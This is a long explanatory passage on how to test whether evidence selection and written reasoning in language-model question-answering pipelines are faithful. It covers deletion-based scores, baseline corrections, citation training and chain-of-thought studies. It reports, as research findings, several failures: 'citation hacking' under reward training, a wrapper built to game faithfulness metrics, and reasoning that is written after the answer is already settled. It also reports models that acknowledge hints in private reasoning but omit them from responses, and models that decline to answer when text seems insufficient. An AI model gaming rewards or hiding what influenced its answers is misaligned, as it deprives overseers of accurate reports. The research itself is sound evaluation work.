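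Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are hard to interpret without a random selection for comparison. For methods that rank words by importance instead of selecting a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues computed both scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and averaged the results. On film reviews, a random ranking scored 0.330 for sufficiency, where lower is better, and 0.058 for comprehensiveness, where higher is better. LIME, which estimates each word's importance by altering the input many times, did better on both, with 0.093 and 0.187. But on e-SNLI, which has pairs of very short texts, a random ranking had better sufficiency (0.487) than a ranking by attention weights (0.583).

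Both tests also depend on the length of the selection. A selector that kept the whole text would have perfect sufficiency, and removing its selection would leave the model with no text. Comparisons are therefore fair only between selections of about the same length.

### Applying the scores to a pipeline

DeYoung and colleagues call systems whose second stage receives only the selected evidence "inherently faithful". For these systems, they measured only how well the selections matched the evidence that people had marked, and did not compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

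Sufficiency is uninformative for the answering stage of a pipeline. That stage sees only the selection, never the full text, so the two probabilities that sufficiency compares are the same. Suppose the selector passes on only fact 3 of the Curie passage, about the Nobel Prizes, and the answering stage recalls the Vistula. Sufficiency is exactly zero, as it would be if the selector had passed on facts 1 and 4. Removing the selection leaves the answering stage with only the question, so its comprehensiveness is the drop in probability to the closed-book baseline.

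The tests are more informative if the evaluator runs the selector again on the altered text. Given only facts 1 and 4, the selector should select both. If it now selects only fact 1, its original choice depended on sentences it left out, or on chance. Given only facts 2, 3 and 5, it might select the two facts about Pierre's birthplace, which would change the answer to "the Seine" and make comprehensiveness high.

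Suppose the passage also has a sixth fact, "Marie Curie was born in a city on the Vistula." The selector first picks facts 1 and 4. When the evaluator deletes them, the selector picks fact 6 instead, and the answer stays the same. Comprehensiveness is close to zero because the source offers another way to the answer, even though the original answer may have depended entirely on facts 1 and 4. An evaluator who saves the new selection can tell whether the pipeline found duplicate evidence or answered from memory.

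Duplicate evidence can also lower comprehensiveness scores for ordinary classifiers. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia comment containing two insults, of which the annotator marked only one. Removing the marked words barely changed the classifier's predicted probability that the comment was a personal attack, so comprehensiveness was only 0.001.

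The other way to make the tests meaningful is to use a different reader, such as a single model that can take in the whole source. The evaluator separately gives it the full text, the selection, and the text without the selection. Zhao and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind when they measured EviOmni's accuracy with all the passages and with the evidence alone. This method shows how much of the useful information the selector kept, but it doesn't explain the pipeline's own answer, because a different model produced the scores.

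### Correcting for the closed-book baseline

Suppose a single model reads the Curie passage and answers "the Vistula". The evaluator measures the probability of that answer under four conditions (the figures are invented):

| What the model gets along with the question | Probability of "the Vistula" |
|---|---|
| The full passage | 0.90 |
| Only the selection | 0.88 |
| The passage without the selection | 0.85 |
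| No text | 0.80 |

Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Taken at face value, the sufficiency score means the selection is almost perfect, while the comprehensiveness score means it is almost irrelevant.

Both scores are small because the model already gave the answer a probability of 0.80 without any text. The passage could add only 0.10. Carton and colleagues call this amount the *null difference*, and divide by it:

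share recovered = (p(selection only) − p(no text)) / (p(full text) − p(no text)) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 80%

share lost = (p(full text) − p(text without the selection)) / (p(full text) − p(no text)) = 0.05 / 0.10 = 50%

The selection recovers 80 percent of what the passage contributed, while deleting it loses 50 percent, which can happen if the passage partly repeats itself. The correction also helps identify useless selections. If fact 3 alone left the probability at 0.80, its raw sufficiency of 0.10 would seem good, but the fact would recover nothing.

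Carton and colleagues' classifier for personal attacks labeled an empty input "no attack". One harmless comment, which ended "have a good one", had a sufficiency of 0.971 out of 1 even though people had marked none of it as evidence. After the correction, the evidence for "no attack" across the dataset was barely more informative than an empty input.

For question answering, the evaluator should remove the text and keep the question. The corrected score is unreliable when the model gives the answer nearly the same probability with or without the text. If that probability is 0.90 with the full text and 0.89 with no text, a random fluctuation of 0.01 changes the score by 100 percentage points. If the text doesn't raise the probability, the score is undefined. A careful report would give the four probabilities alongside the percentages and separate out the questions where the text made almost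 no difference.

### Sufficient for a model and sufficient for a careful reader

A selection can be sufficient for a model that already knows the missing facts but insufficient for a reader who relies only on the text. For example, if the question is which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace, the sentence "Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw" is enough for a model that knows which river runs through Warsaw, but a reader using only that sentence can't answer.

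Good evidence can also score low for sufficiency. Carton and colleagues describe a pair of sentences in which a man "sits" on a couch and then is "laying" on it. Those two words show that the sentences conflict, but the classifier hadn't learned this, so the two words scored 0.002 out of 1 for sufficiency. On five of six datasets, human-marked evidence scored lower with RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than with much simpler classifiers.

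*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's context as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. This definition does not depend on any model's confidence. Sufficiency can be judged without knowing the correct answer, and the text may be wrong. For example, if the text gives Paris as Marie Curie's birthplace, facts 1 and 5 are sufficient for the answer "the Seine".

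When judging sufficiency, a reader may combine facts in the text but may not supply missing ones. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Ambiguous or contradictory text is insufficient unless something in it resolves the ambiguity or contradiction. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a mention of Ali's train to Marseille would show that it is France.

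Joren and colleagues applied this definition at scale by having Gemini 1.5 Pro label each pair of question and text. Its labels matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples, compared with 81 percent for checking whether the text contained the known correct answer.

In a comparison of models on questions with sufficient and insufficient context, the strongest models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Many of these answers came from what the model had learned in training. Others were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions or correct readings of ambiguous ones. The labeling model also mislabeled some questions.

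Models reached some correct answers by combining the text with memory. One question asked which role an actress from a particular film had played in a television series. The text listed the film's actresses but not the television role, so the model had to find the name in the text and recall the role. Models still gave correct answers from insufficient text after Joren and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer without any text.

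Correcting for the closed-book baseline can still give a fact too much credit. Suppose a model has memorized that Warsaw is on the Vistula but not where Marie Curie was born. Without any text, it gives "the Vistula" a low probability. With only fact 1, which gives her birthplace, it may give that answer as high a probability as with the full passage. The corrected score would then credit fact 1 with everything the passage contributed, even though the river came from the model's memory. A careful reader would catch this, because fact 1 doesn't mention a river.

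Joren and colleagues define sufficiency for all the text a model receives, but an evaluator could apply their definition separately to the source and to the selection. In the Curie example, the source is insufficient because its two search results conflict, while the single sentence about the Vistula that the selector passed on is sufficient. If the selection is sufficient and the source is not, the selector settled something that the source left open.

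### Unnatural inputs

A model may lose confidence after a deletion because the evidence is gone or because the remaining text is strange. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, point out that such tests try to explain a model's behaviour on natural documents by its behaviour on fragments that look nothing like them. One proposed remedy is to train a new model on what remains, as ROAR does, but the test then measures a different model from the one to be explained. Another is to include randomly masked texts in the original training so that texts with gaps are no longer unfamiliar inputs.

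The problem is smaller for pipelines that use large language models, because evaluators can delete whole sentences and leave readable text, and because the answering stage normally receives a short selection. A different problem is that many current models decline to answer if a document seems to lack the answer, as Yeh and Li's instruction-tuned Gemma did.

Given the Curie passage without facts 1 and 4, such a model might reply that the passage doesn't mention the river. If the probability of "the Vistula" fell to 0.10, the corrected loss would be 0.80 / 0.10, or 800 percent. Carton and colleagues cap the corrected scores at 100 percent, so the selection would look perfectly comprehensive. But the model would have refused because the remaining text was unhelpful, even though it could have answered from memory. A counterfactual edit avoids this problem because the passage still contains an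 answer.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that raises both scores without changing the explanations. A small classifier detects whether the input is an ordinary text, a selection by itself, or a text with its selection removed. For an ordinary text, the wrapper returns the original model's output. It assigns the answer full confidence when the input is a selection by itself and zero confidence when the selection has been removed.

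Adding a wrapper to a film-review classifier raised its comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 when the highlights came from attention weights, without changing its predictions or highlights on ordinary reviews. With the wrapper, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores of random highlights added up to 0.77 out of a possible 1, with sufficiency reversed so that higher is better. The best method without the wrapper reached 0.37.

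A model trained to get good sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores could learn, without anyone intending it, to assign high confidence to text that looks like a selection and low confidence to text that doesn't. The scores also depend on the model as much as on the selection. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, improved both scores by training classifiers to be less sensitive to small changes in their input and to attend to the words that a separate method rated as important. Such gains may be genuine, but a higher score doesn't by itself show that the method of selecting evidence improved.

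### High scores and legal experts

High scores on these tests don't guarantee evidence that a person can use. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a small classifier for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used several methods to extract evidence for its predictions. MaRC, which searches directly for words that satisfy both tests, scored best, with 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness on scales corrected for the baseline, where 1 is best. Random words scored 0.25 and 0.45.

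A legal expert then judged the extracted text from ten cases without reading anything else about them. In seven cases, MaRC's evidence neither supported the finding of a violation nor was enough to reach it. ISR, the method with the second-highest comprehensiveness, failed in both ways in nine cases. Much of the evidence was unreadable, such as "the city . 6 . on an". Whole paragraphs that another expert had chosen from the same cases were far more useful, and they totaled 3,959 tokens, compared with 5,183 for MaRC's evidence.

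The scores may still be correct despite these results. The classifier may have relied on those fragments, in which case the evidence was faithful but implausible. However, the automatic measures also gave conflicting results. Selections based on attention weights preserved the classifier's accuracy best, but their corrected sufficiency of 0.26 was about the same as for random words. The expert review was also small, with one person judging ten cases.

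Experts are expensive, so Namazov and colleagues tested language models as judges. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.40 for agreement with the expert on sufficiency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With only 30 documents, the uncertainty range was 0.05 to 0.71. Newer models may do better, but the 93 percent that Joren and colleagues got on general-knowledge questions doesn't carry over to every subject.

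### Deleting text to find what mattered

Researchers can also use deletion to find evidence, not just to test it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* sources, which support a statement, from *contributive* ones, which caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, nothing in the text corroborates the answer, but the misread sentence contributed to it.

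Their method looks for contributive sources:

1. Record the model's answer from the full text.
2. Delete a random set of sentences and compute the probability, p, of the same answer. Repeat this with other random sets.
3. Fit a simple equation that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) as a constant plus a weight for every sentence that is present. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter.
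4. Take the weights as the importance of each sentence.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Deleting sentences at random also works when the text contains duplicates, whereas removing one sentence at a time does not. Suppose two sentences each contain the answer, and the model needs only one of them. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. If each is present at random half the time, including one makes a difference whenever the other is missing, so each gets about half the credit.

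In a pipeline, an evaluator could apply this method to the answering stage by deleting sentences from the selection. If the selector passed on facts 1, 3 and 4, the weights would show whether the Nobel Prizes in fact 3 affected the answer. The evaluator could also delete sentences from the source and rerun the selector each time, to find which sentences affect the pipeline as a whole.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the method to shorten texts. The model answered from the full text, the method found the sentences that mattered most for that answer, and the model answered again from those sentences alone. This made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters more accurate on two question-answering datasets. The selector in this select-then-answer pipeline is designed to pick evidence that fits an answer the model has already given.

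### Deleting text to train citations

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the two tests into a reward for models that cite sentences from a long text. For each statement, they add the drop in log probability when the cited sentences are missing to the change when only those sentences remain:

[log p(full text) − log p(text without citations)] + [log p(citations only) − log p(full text)]

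The full-text terms cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(citations only) − log p(text without citations)

With the invented Curie figures, the reward is log 0.88 − log 0.85, or about 0.035. As with EviOmni's rewards, statements that the model can produce from memory contribute little to training.

The experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already wrote citations. For each statement, the program sampled ten sets of citations and kept the one with the highest reward, which is computed without human annotation. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements, and the average score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model to prefer the winning citations gave 77.9 without the extra sampling, and doing both gave 79.1.

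The winning citations were slightly longer on average, and a model trained on them without correcting for length learned to cite more text without citing better. Across all the test sets, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and the score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the losing citations until both had the same length, and the HotpotQA score rose to 71.5.

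Other systems that train citations with rewards have had the same problem. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls it "citation hacking", in which a search agent cites everything it retrieved, and its training method penalizes irrelevant citations. *RSAT* (2026), a method for answering questions about tables, produced far too many citations when trained without its reward for brevity. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained without the reward for faithful citations, its faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117. Its citations still pointed to real cells but were essentially random. Its answers were as accurate as before, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

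### Scoring only the correct answers

Evaluators sometimes test explanations only where the model's answer was correct. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this distorts the result. If a model can pass or fail a test of faithfulness on each question, the gap between its pass rate on correct answers and its pass rate on all answers is exactly

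gap = Cov(passes, correct) / P(correct)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the model passes the test more often on questions it answers correctly than on those it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and passes the test on 30 of those and 20 of the others. Its true pass rate is 50 percent, but an evaluator who scores only the correct answers will report 60 percent.

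Pan and Pan changed one intermediate value in arithmetic problems and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7 percent of all 1,000 problems and on 58.1 percent of those it had originally solved. All four models that made any mistakes had a higher pass rate on the problems they had originally solved, though for two of them the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap arose partly because easier problems are easier to solve both before and after a change.

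They didn't study evidence selection, where the distortion could go either way. A model answers many questions correctly from memory, and it may depend least on the evidence for those. Dropping the wrong answers also removes the cases where a bad selection misled the answering stage, which are among the most useful for judging a selector.

### Which tests to run, and in what order

The later tests are hard to interpret without the earlier ones, so a careful evaluator would work through them in this order:

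1. Run the unchanged pipeline several times on every question, and save each selection and answer. The variation between runs is the noise that any later change has to exceed.
2. Run the answering stage with the question and no selection. This gives the closed-book baseline, and shows on which questions the text could have made a difference.
3. Ask a careful reader, who doesn't know the system's answer, whether the source settles the question and whether the selection does.
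4. Delete the selection from the source, run both stages again, and read the new selection. Repeat this with randomly chosen sentences of the same total length. If the answer survives, the new selection will show whether the source contained a duplicate.
5. Delete random parts of the selection and run only the answering stage, to find out which of the selected sentences it used.
6. Edit the source so that a different answer becomes correct, and run both stages again. This matters most where step 2 showed that the model already knew the answer, because deletion can't separate the text from memory there.
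7. Check whether the selector starts from an answer, by giving it hints or by planting words from the answer in an irrelevant passage.
8. Compute every score over all the questions, including those the pipeline got wrong, and report the scores for correct answers separately if they are of interest.

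## What can be known about the reasoning inside each stage

Premise 5 requires each stage to perform the function it is named for. A selector that decides on an answer before selecting evidence violates this premise, but the premise also applies to the inference model and the halter. Both are language models, and nobody can read their computation directly.

Creswell and Shanahan make each step of a selection-inference system small enough for a user to check without knowing how the model reasoned inside it. A reader who sees facts 1 and 4 next to "Marie Curie's birthplace stands on the river Vistula" can tell that the sentence follows from them. Creswell and colleagues add that a person who spots a bad inference can replace it with a correct one and rerun the later steps.

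### Checking a step and explaining it

Checking a step means deciding whether its conclusion follows from its premises, while explaining it means describing how the model got from the premises to the conclusion.

When Creswell and Shanahan inspected EntailmentWriter's proofs for logic puzzles, they found that it often "cheats" by making a last inference that helps to answer the question but doesn't follow from the statements it has just selected. On those puzzles, EntailmentWriter and the model that wrote its proof and answer in one pass matched the reference conclusions better than the selection-inference system did, but they were worse at choosing the supporting statements. They seem to have reached many correct conclusions through reasoning that their proofs didn't record, a gap that a careful reader would notice.

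An inference model that recalls the Vistula from training passes the check as easily as one that combines the two facts. A valid step is therefore a good reason to accept this answer, but it doesn't reliably predict what the system will do when the text changes.

### How reliable single steps are

Single steps are very reliable on logic puzzles. Creswell and colleagues report that their fine-tuned inference model got over 99 percent of test steps right. Creswell and Shanahan got 100 percent on puzzles of one to three steps and 99.9 percent on five-step puzzles, counting only exact matches with the reference conclusion. But these steps have such a rigid form that a few lines of code could do them. For example, the only conclusion to draw from "If someone is cold then they see the cow" and "the squirrel is cold" is that the squirrel sees the cow.

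The science questions are closer to ordinary text, and the evidence there is much weaker. The inference model's conclusions scored 0.69 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two sentences share in the same order. Creswell and Shanahan take this as a sign that the model is accurate, but the score can't be converted into an error rate. If the reference is "Warsaw stands on the river Vistula", the wrong sentence "Paris stands on the river Vistula" scores 0.83, while the correct sentence "The Vistula runs through Warsaw" scores 0.36. Someone would have to read the conclusions to find out how many were correct.

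Both tests also gave the inference model a valid selection, which a running system may not provide. On five-step puzzles, the full system without search answered 38.4 percent correctly, even though the inference model was right 99.9 percent of the time and the halter made no mistakes when given the reference proofs. Nearly all the failures must have started with the selector, so a reader who checks only the inferences could approve every step of a trace that doesn't lead to the answer.

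### How errors add up over a chain

Suppose that 2 percent of inferences are wrong and that errors are independent of each other. The probability that a five-step chain has no error is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

so nearly 10 percent of such chains contain at least one wrong step. Over twenty steps the probability of no error falls to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668, and a third of the chains contain one. At the 0.1 percent error rate that Creswell and Shanahan measured on five-step puzzles, only 0.5 percent of five-step chains would.

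Errors probably aren't independent, since a confusing passage can cause mistakes in several steps in a row. If all the errors fell in the same few chains, only 2 percent of five-step chains would contain one. If no two errors ever fell in the same chain, the figure would be 10 percent, which is the worst case and close to what independence would give.

A false inference does no harm if the loop never uses it, but it stays in the context, where the selector may pick it later. Creswell and colleagues suggest adding verifiers to keep such inferences out. A reader who caught nine out of ten errors would cut the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent per step, and to about 1 percent per five-step chain. This large reduction would not require any explanation of how the model works.

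When a model writes all its steps in one call, a written error may not affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step and correct it without writing the correction, often in multi-step maths problems where they can use memorised knowledge. The right answer then comes from computation that the written steps leave out. Separate calls make such unwritten corrections harder, because the inference model never receives the question.

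### A chain the model would itself endorse

A chain of statements can support an answer even if the model would reject some of them when asked about each separately. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) presents a system that tries to rule this out. They call a chain *faithful* if the answer follows from it, which is closer to validity than to either kind of faithfulness used so far. They call it *truthful* if it reflects the system's own beliefs, and they count a statement as a belief if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true.

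Entailer has no source text and draws its premises from what the model learned in training. For a multiple-choice question, it works like this:

1. Turn each answer choice into a statement, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity".
2. Have a model with 11 billion parameters write premises that would imply it, such as "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity".
3. Ask the same model how likely each premise is to be true and how likely the step is to be valid, and multiply these scores.
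4. Try to support each premise in the same way, and keep the longer proof only if it raises the score.
5. Return the answer choice with the best proof.

In an invented example, the model might score the statement about armor only 0.60 when asked directly, but score the two premises 0.95 and 0.98 and the step 0.97. The proof would then score about 0.90, because the system has replaced a doubtful claim with two that the model scores higher.

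This did not reduce accuracy. Entailer scored 75.2 and 75.4 percent on two sets of questions, compared with 75.2 and 74.1 percent for the same model answering directly. People judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70 percent of its proofs, compared with 34 percent of the explanations from an earlier system that wrote them freely. But self-checking missed many faults. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions from one set that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right. They attributed 33 percent of these errors to a false belief, 47 percent to faulty reasoning, and the rest to flawed questions. One proof concluded that seeds are often found inside a strawberry, from the premises that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a fruit.

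A pipeline that answers from a document aims to report what the document implies, even when the model would disagree with it. In the altered Curie passage, a large model would probably reject the premise "Marie Curie's birthplace was Paris" if asked. The chain that leads from this premise to the Seine is valid but not truthful in Entailer's sense, and a user who wants to know what the document implies should still prefer it.

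A truthful chain doesn't explain much about the model either. When Entailer's model gives a premise a score of 0.95, it produces that score through the same kind of opaque computation it would use for a direct answer. Tafjord and colleagues also note that a model may confirm two contradictory statements, which leaves its beliefs unclear.

### Answering subquestions in separate calls

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic measured whether separate calls make written reasoning more faithful. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They compared three ways of reasoning before answering:

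- *Chain of thought*: the model reasons step by step in one call.
- *Chain-of-thought decomposition*: the model writes subquestions and answers them, still in one call.
- *Factored decomposition*: the model writes subquestions, and a new call answers each one without the original question. The model can then revise its list using those answers and ask again. A last call gets the original question with all the subquestions and answers.

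One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the factored version, one call gives the year The Shins formed (1996), another gives the year Paramore formed (2004), and the last compares the dates. The calls that answer subquestions are in much the same position as the inference model in Selection-Inference, except that they get a question instead of selected facts.

Researchers have run three kinds of test. They cut the reasoning short and measured how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. They inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. They also biased the prompt towards a particular answer, either by having the user suggest a wrong one or by making "A" the correct choice in every worked example. The model never mentioned these biases in the reasoning they examined, so a drop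 in accuracy meant that something unstated had affected the answer.

| Measure, averaged over the four datasets | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one call | Decomposition in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means it needed more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
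| Accuracy lost to a biased prompt | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

Separate calls scored highest on every test of faithfulness, but they were the least accurate of the methods that used reasoning, 4.2 points below chain of thought. They were still more accurate than a prompt with worked examples and no reasoning, which scored 79.7 percent.

The model lost some accuracy because it wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. It sometimes repeated an unanswerable subquestion instead of fixing it. In other cases, the subanswers supported more than one choice, and the last call picked one without discussing the conflict. Selection-inference systems have less trouble with missing context because their statements usually make sense alone, but a selected statement such as "It stands on the river Vistula" would cause the same problem.

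Missing context can also make a system look more faithful than it is. In a further test, users described their own views before asking a question, and the model disagreed with the user in 14.7 percent of answers when it used separate calls, against 4.7 percent when it used chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not count this as better faithfulness, because they think the model failed to write subquestions that would have revealed the user's views.

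The main results show that the last call depended on the written subanswers, and that a hint in the original question had less influence on the answer. They don't show how the model produced "1996", which came from memory inside a call as opaque as any other. The study also covers only one old model and would be worth repeating with a current one.

### Reasoning written inside a stage

Current models often write out their reasoning before they respond, so a selector or inference model may produce a page of text in a single call. A developer could save this text and read it as a record of what happened in that stage.

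Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model's written reasoning is a good guide to how it reached its answer on some tasks and a poor one on others. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 percent of the time, so the model was mostly writing reasons for an answer it would have given anyway.

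In one algebra problem, researchers changed "24%" to "20%" in a model's written reasoning. The model carried the mistake through and got 6 percent, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67 percent instead of the correct 7.2 percent. The reasoning clearly influenced the answer in this case. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, and paraphrasing it made little difference. So the benefit of reasoning didn't come from extra computing time alone or from information encoded in the particular wording.

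Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, presumably because the larger model could answer without it. Lanham and colleagues stress that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to compare with the written reasoning. They also warn that selection-inference systems could likewise produce reasoning after the conclusion is settled.

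Developers today use models trained specifically on long written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such open-weight models on 498 questions, each with one of six hints towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It judged that the reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of 10,276 cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

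How often models acknowledged a hint varied widely with its type, from 79.4 percent for a leaked answer key to 35.5 percent for a claim that they had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. The totals also depend on how the cases are judged, since a different classification method gave 82.6 percent overall for the same cases.

In a rougher count based on keywords, models mentioned the hint in their private reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time and in their final responses about 28.6 percent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93 percent of the time and never in its responses. A pipeline that passes on and stores only each stage's final output would lose most of these admissions. Storing the private reasoning is inexpensive and would give an auditor a better chance of learning what influenced a selector, though Young's results suggest that the reasoning would often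 omit an influence.

### Splitting a stage into smaller stages

A developer who distrusts the inference model could split its work into separate calls, with one finding the name that two facts share and another writing the conclusion. This would give a reader more steps to check. But a language model would still carry out each step, so the same doubt would apply to each, and further splitting would not make the model's own computation readable.

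Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a way to put numbers on this. They measure the longest sequence of simple operations, each waiting for the one before, that a network can carry out between two readable pieces of text. For a standard language model that means the work behind a single token. With *T* tokens of input, their bound for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, is

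4370 + 8 × log₂ T

The upper bound on the length of the model's unseen computation is 4,490 at its maximum input of 32,768 tokens and 4,418 at 64 tokens, enough for two short facts. Giving the model two sentences instead of a long document therefore lowers the bound by less than 2 percent. The 27-billion-parameter version has a bound of 11,662. The computation that matters for a given token may be much shorter than these bounds, but they suggest that splitting the work into separate calls controls what information each call can use and does very little to limit how much unseen computation it can do with that information.

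The bound assumes that the text between calls is readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific test of which outputs should count as readable. The test is based on how developers built and trained a model, so the model's outputs can pass even if later training has made them hard to understand. The paper also finds that opaque serial depth has grown slowly with the number of layers, but would grow a great deal in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words.

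Splitting can end the regress if the last steps are simple enough for a program to carry out or verify. A program can check every inference in a ProofWriter puzzle by matching the rule to the facts. If the program draws the conclusion itself, as FaiRR's text-matching program does for the final answer, its code is a full explanation of that step. Lanham and colleagues describe a more general method, in which a language model translates a question into a program that computes the answer.

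The Curie passage would suit this approach well. A model could turn facts 1 and 4 into two database records, one linking Marie Curie to Warsaw and one linking Warsaw to the Vistula, and a lookup would return the river. But the model still has to do the translating. If the passage says that a mistaken schoolbook gave Paris as her birthplace, the model has to decide whether to record Paris or Warsaw, and the lookup will use whichever it recorded. Other steps have no rule to check them against. The lion example required an inference from one white lion to "lions are often white", which may be reasonable, but a program could not verify it.

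### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal numbers while it runs. One method is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to extract information from those numbers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from part of their reasoning. They compared the probes with another language model that read only the text so far.

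On MMLU exam questions, many of which mainly need recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before it was apparent from the text, while the models went on writing what looked like deliberation. On harder graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at about the same rate as the reader of the text. Boppana and colleagues found the same pattern when they interrupted the models and made them answer early, so it isn't an artefact of the probes.

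The designers keep steps small so that people can check them, but this may make any reasoning written inside a step a worse explanation of how the model reached its answer. Small steps are easy for a large model, and written reasoning was least informative in this way on easy questions.

A second method, *circuit tracing*, maps which of a model's internal features affected which others as it produced an output. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model made up a plausible line of reasoning for an answer it had been given, which was visible in the map but not in the text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reports that tracing long reasoning is resource-intensive. Selection-inference systems should be among the easier ones to trace because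 each inference call is short, taking in two sentences and writing one.

Interpretability tools might not help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of model behaviour against counterfactual experiments and found that interpretability tools did not improve the explanations, including on a small model with its reasoning switched on.

None of these studies looked at a selector or an inference model in a pipeline. A counterfactual edit would show whether an inference model follows a changed text, without access to the model's internals. On the original Curie passage, where text and memory agree, a researcher could use a probe to check whether "Vistula" can be read from the model's internal numbers after fact 1, before the model reaches fact 4. Finding it would show only that the model had recalled the river. To learn whether the recalled name affected the conclusion, the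 researcher would have to replace it inside the model with the name of another river and see whether the written sentence changed.
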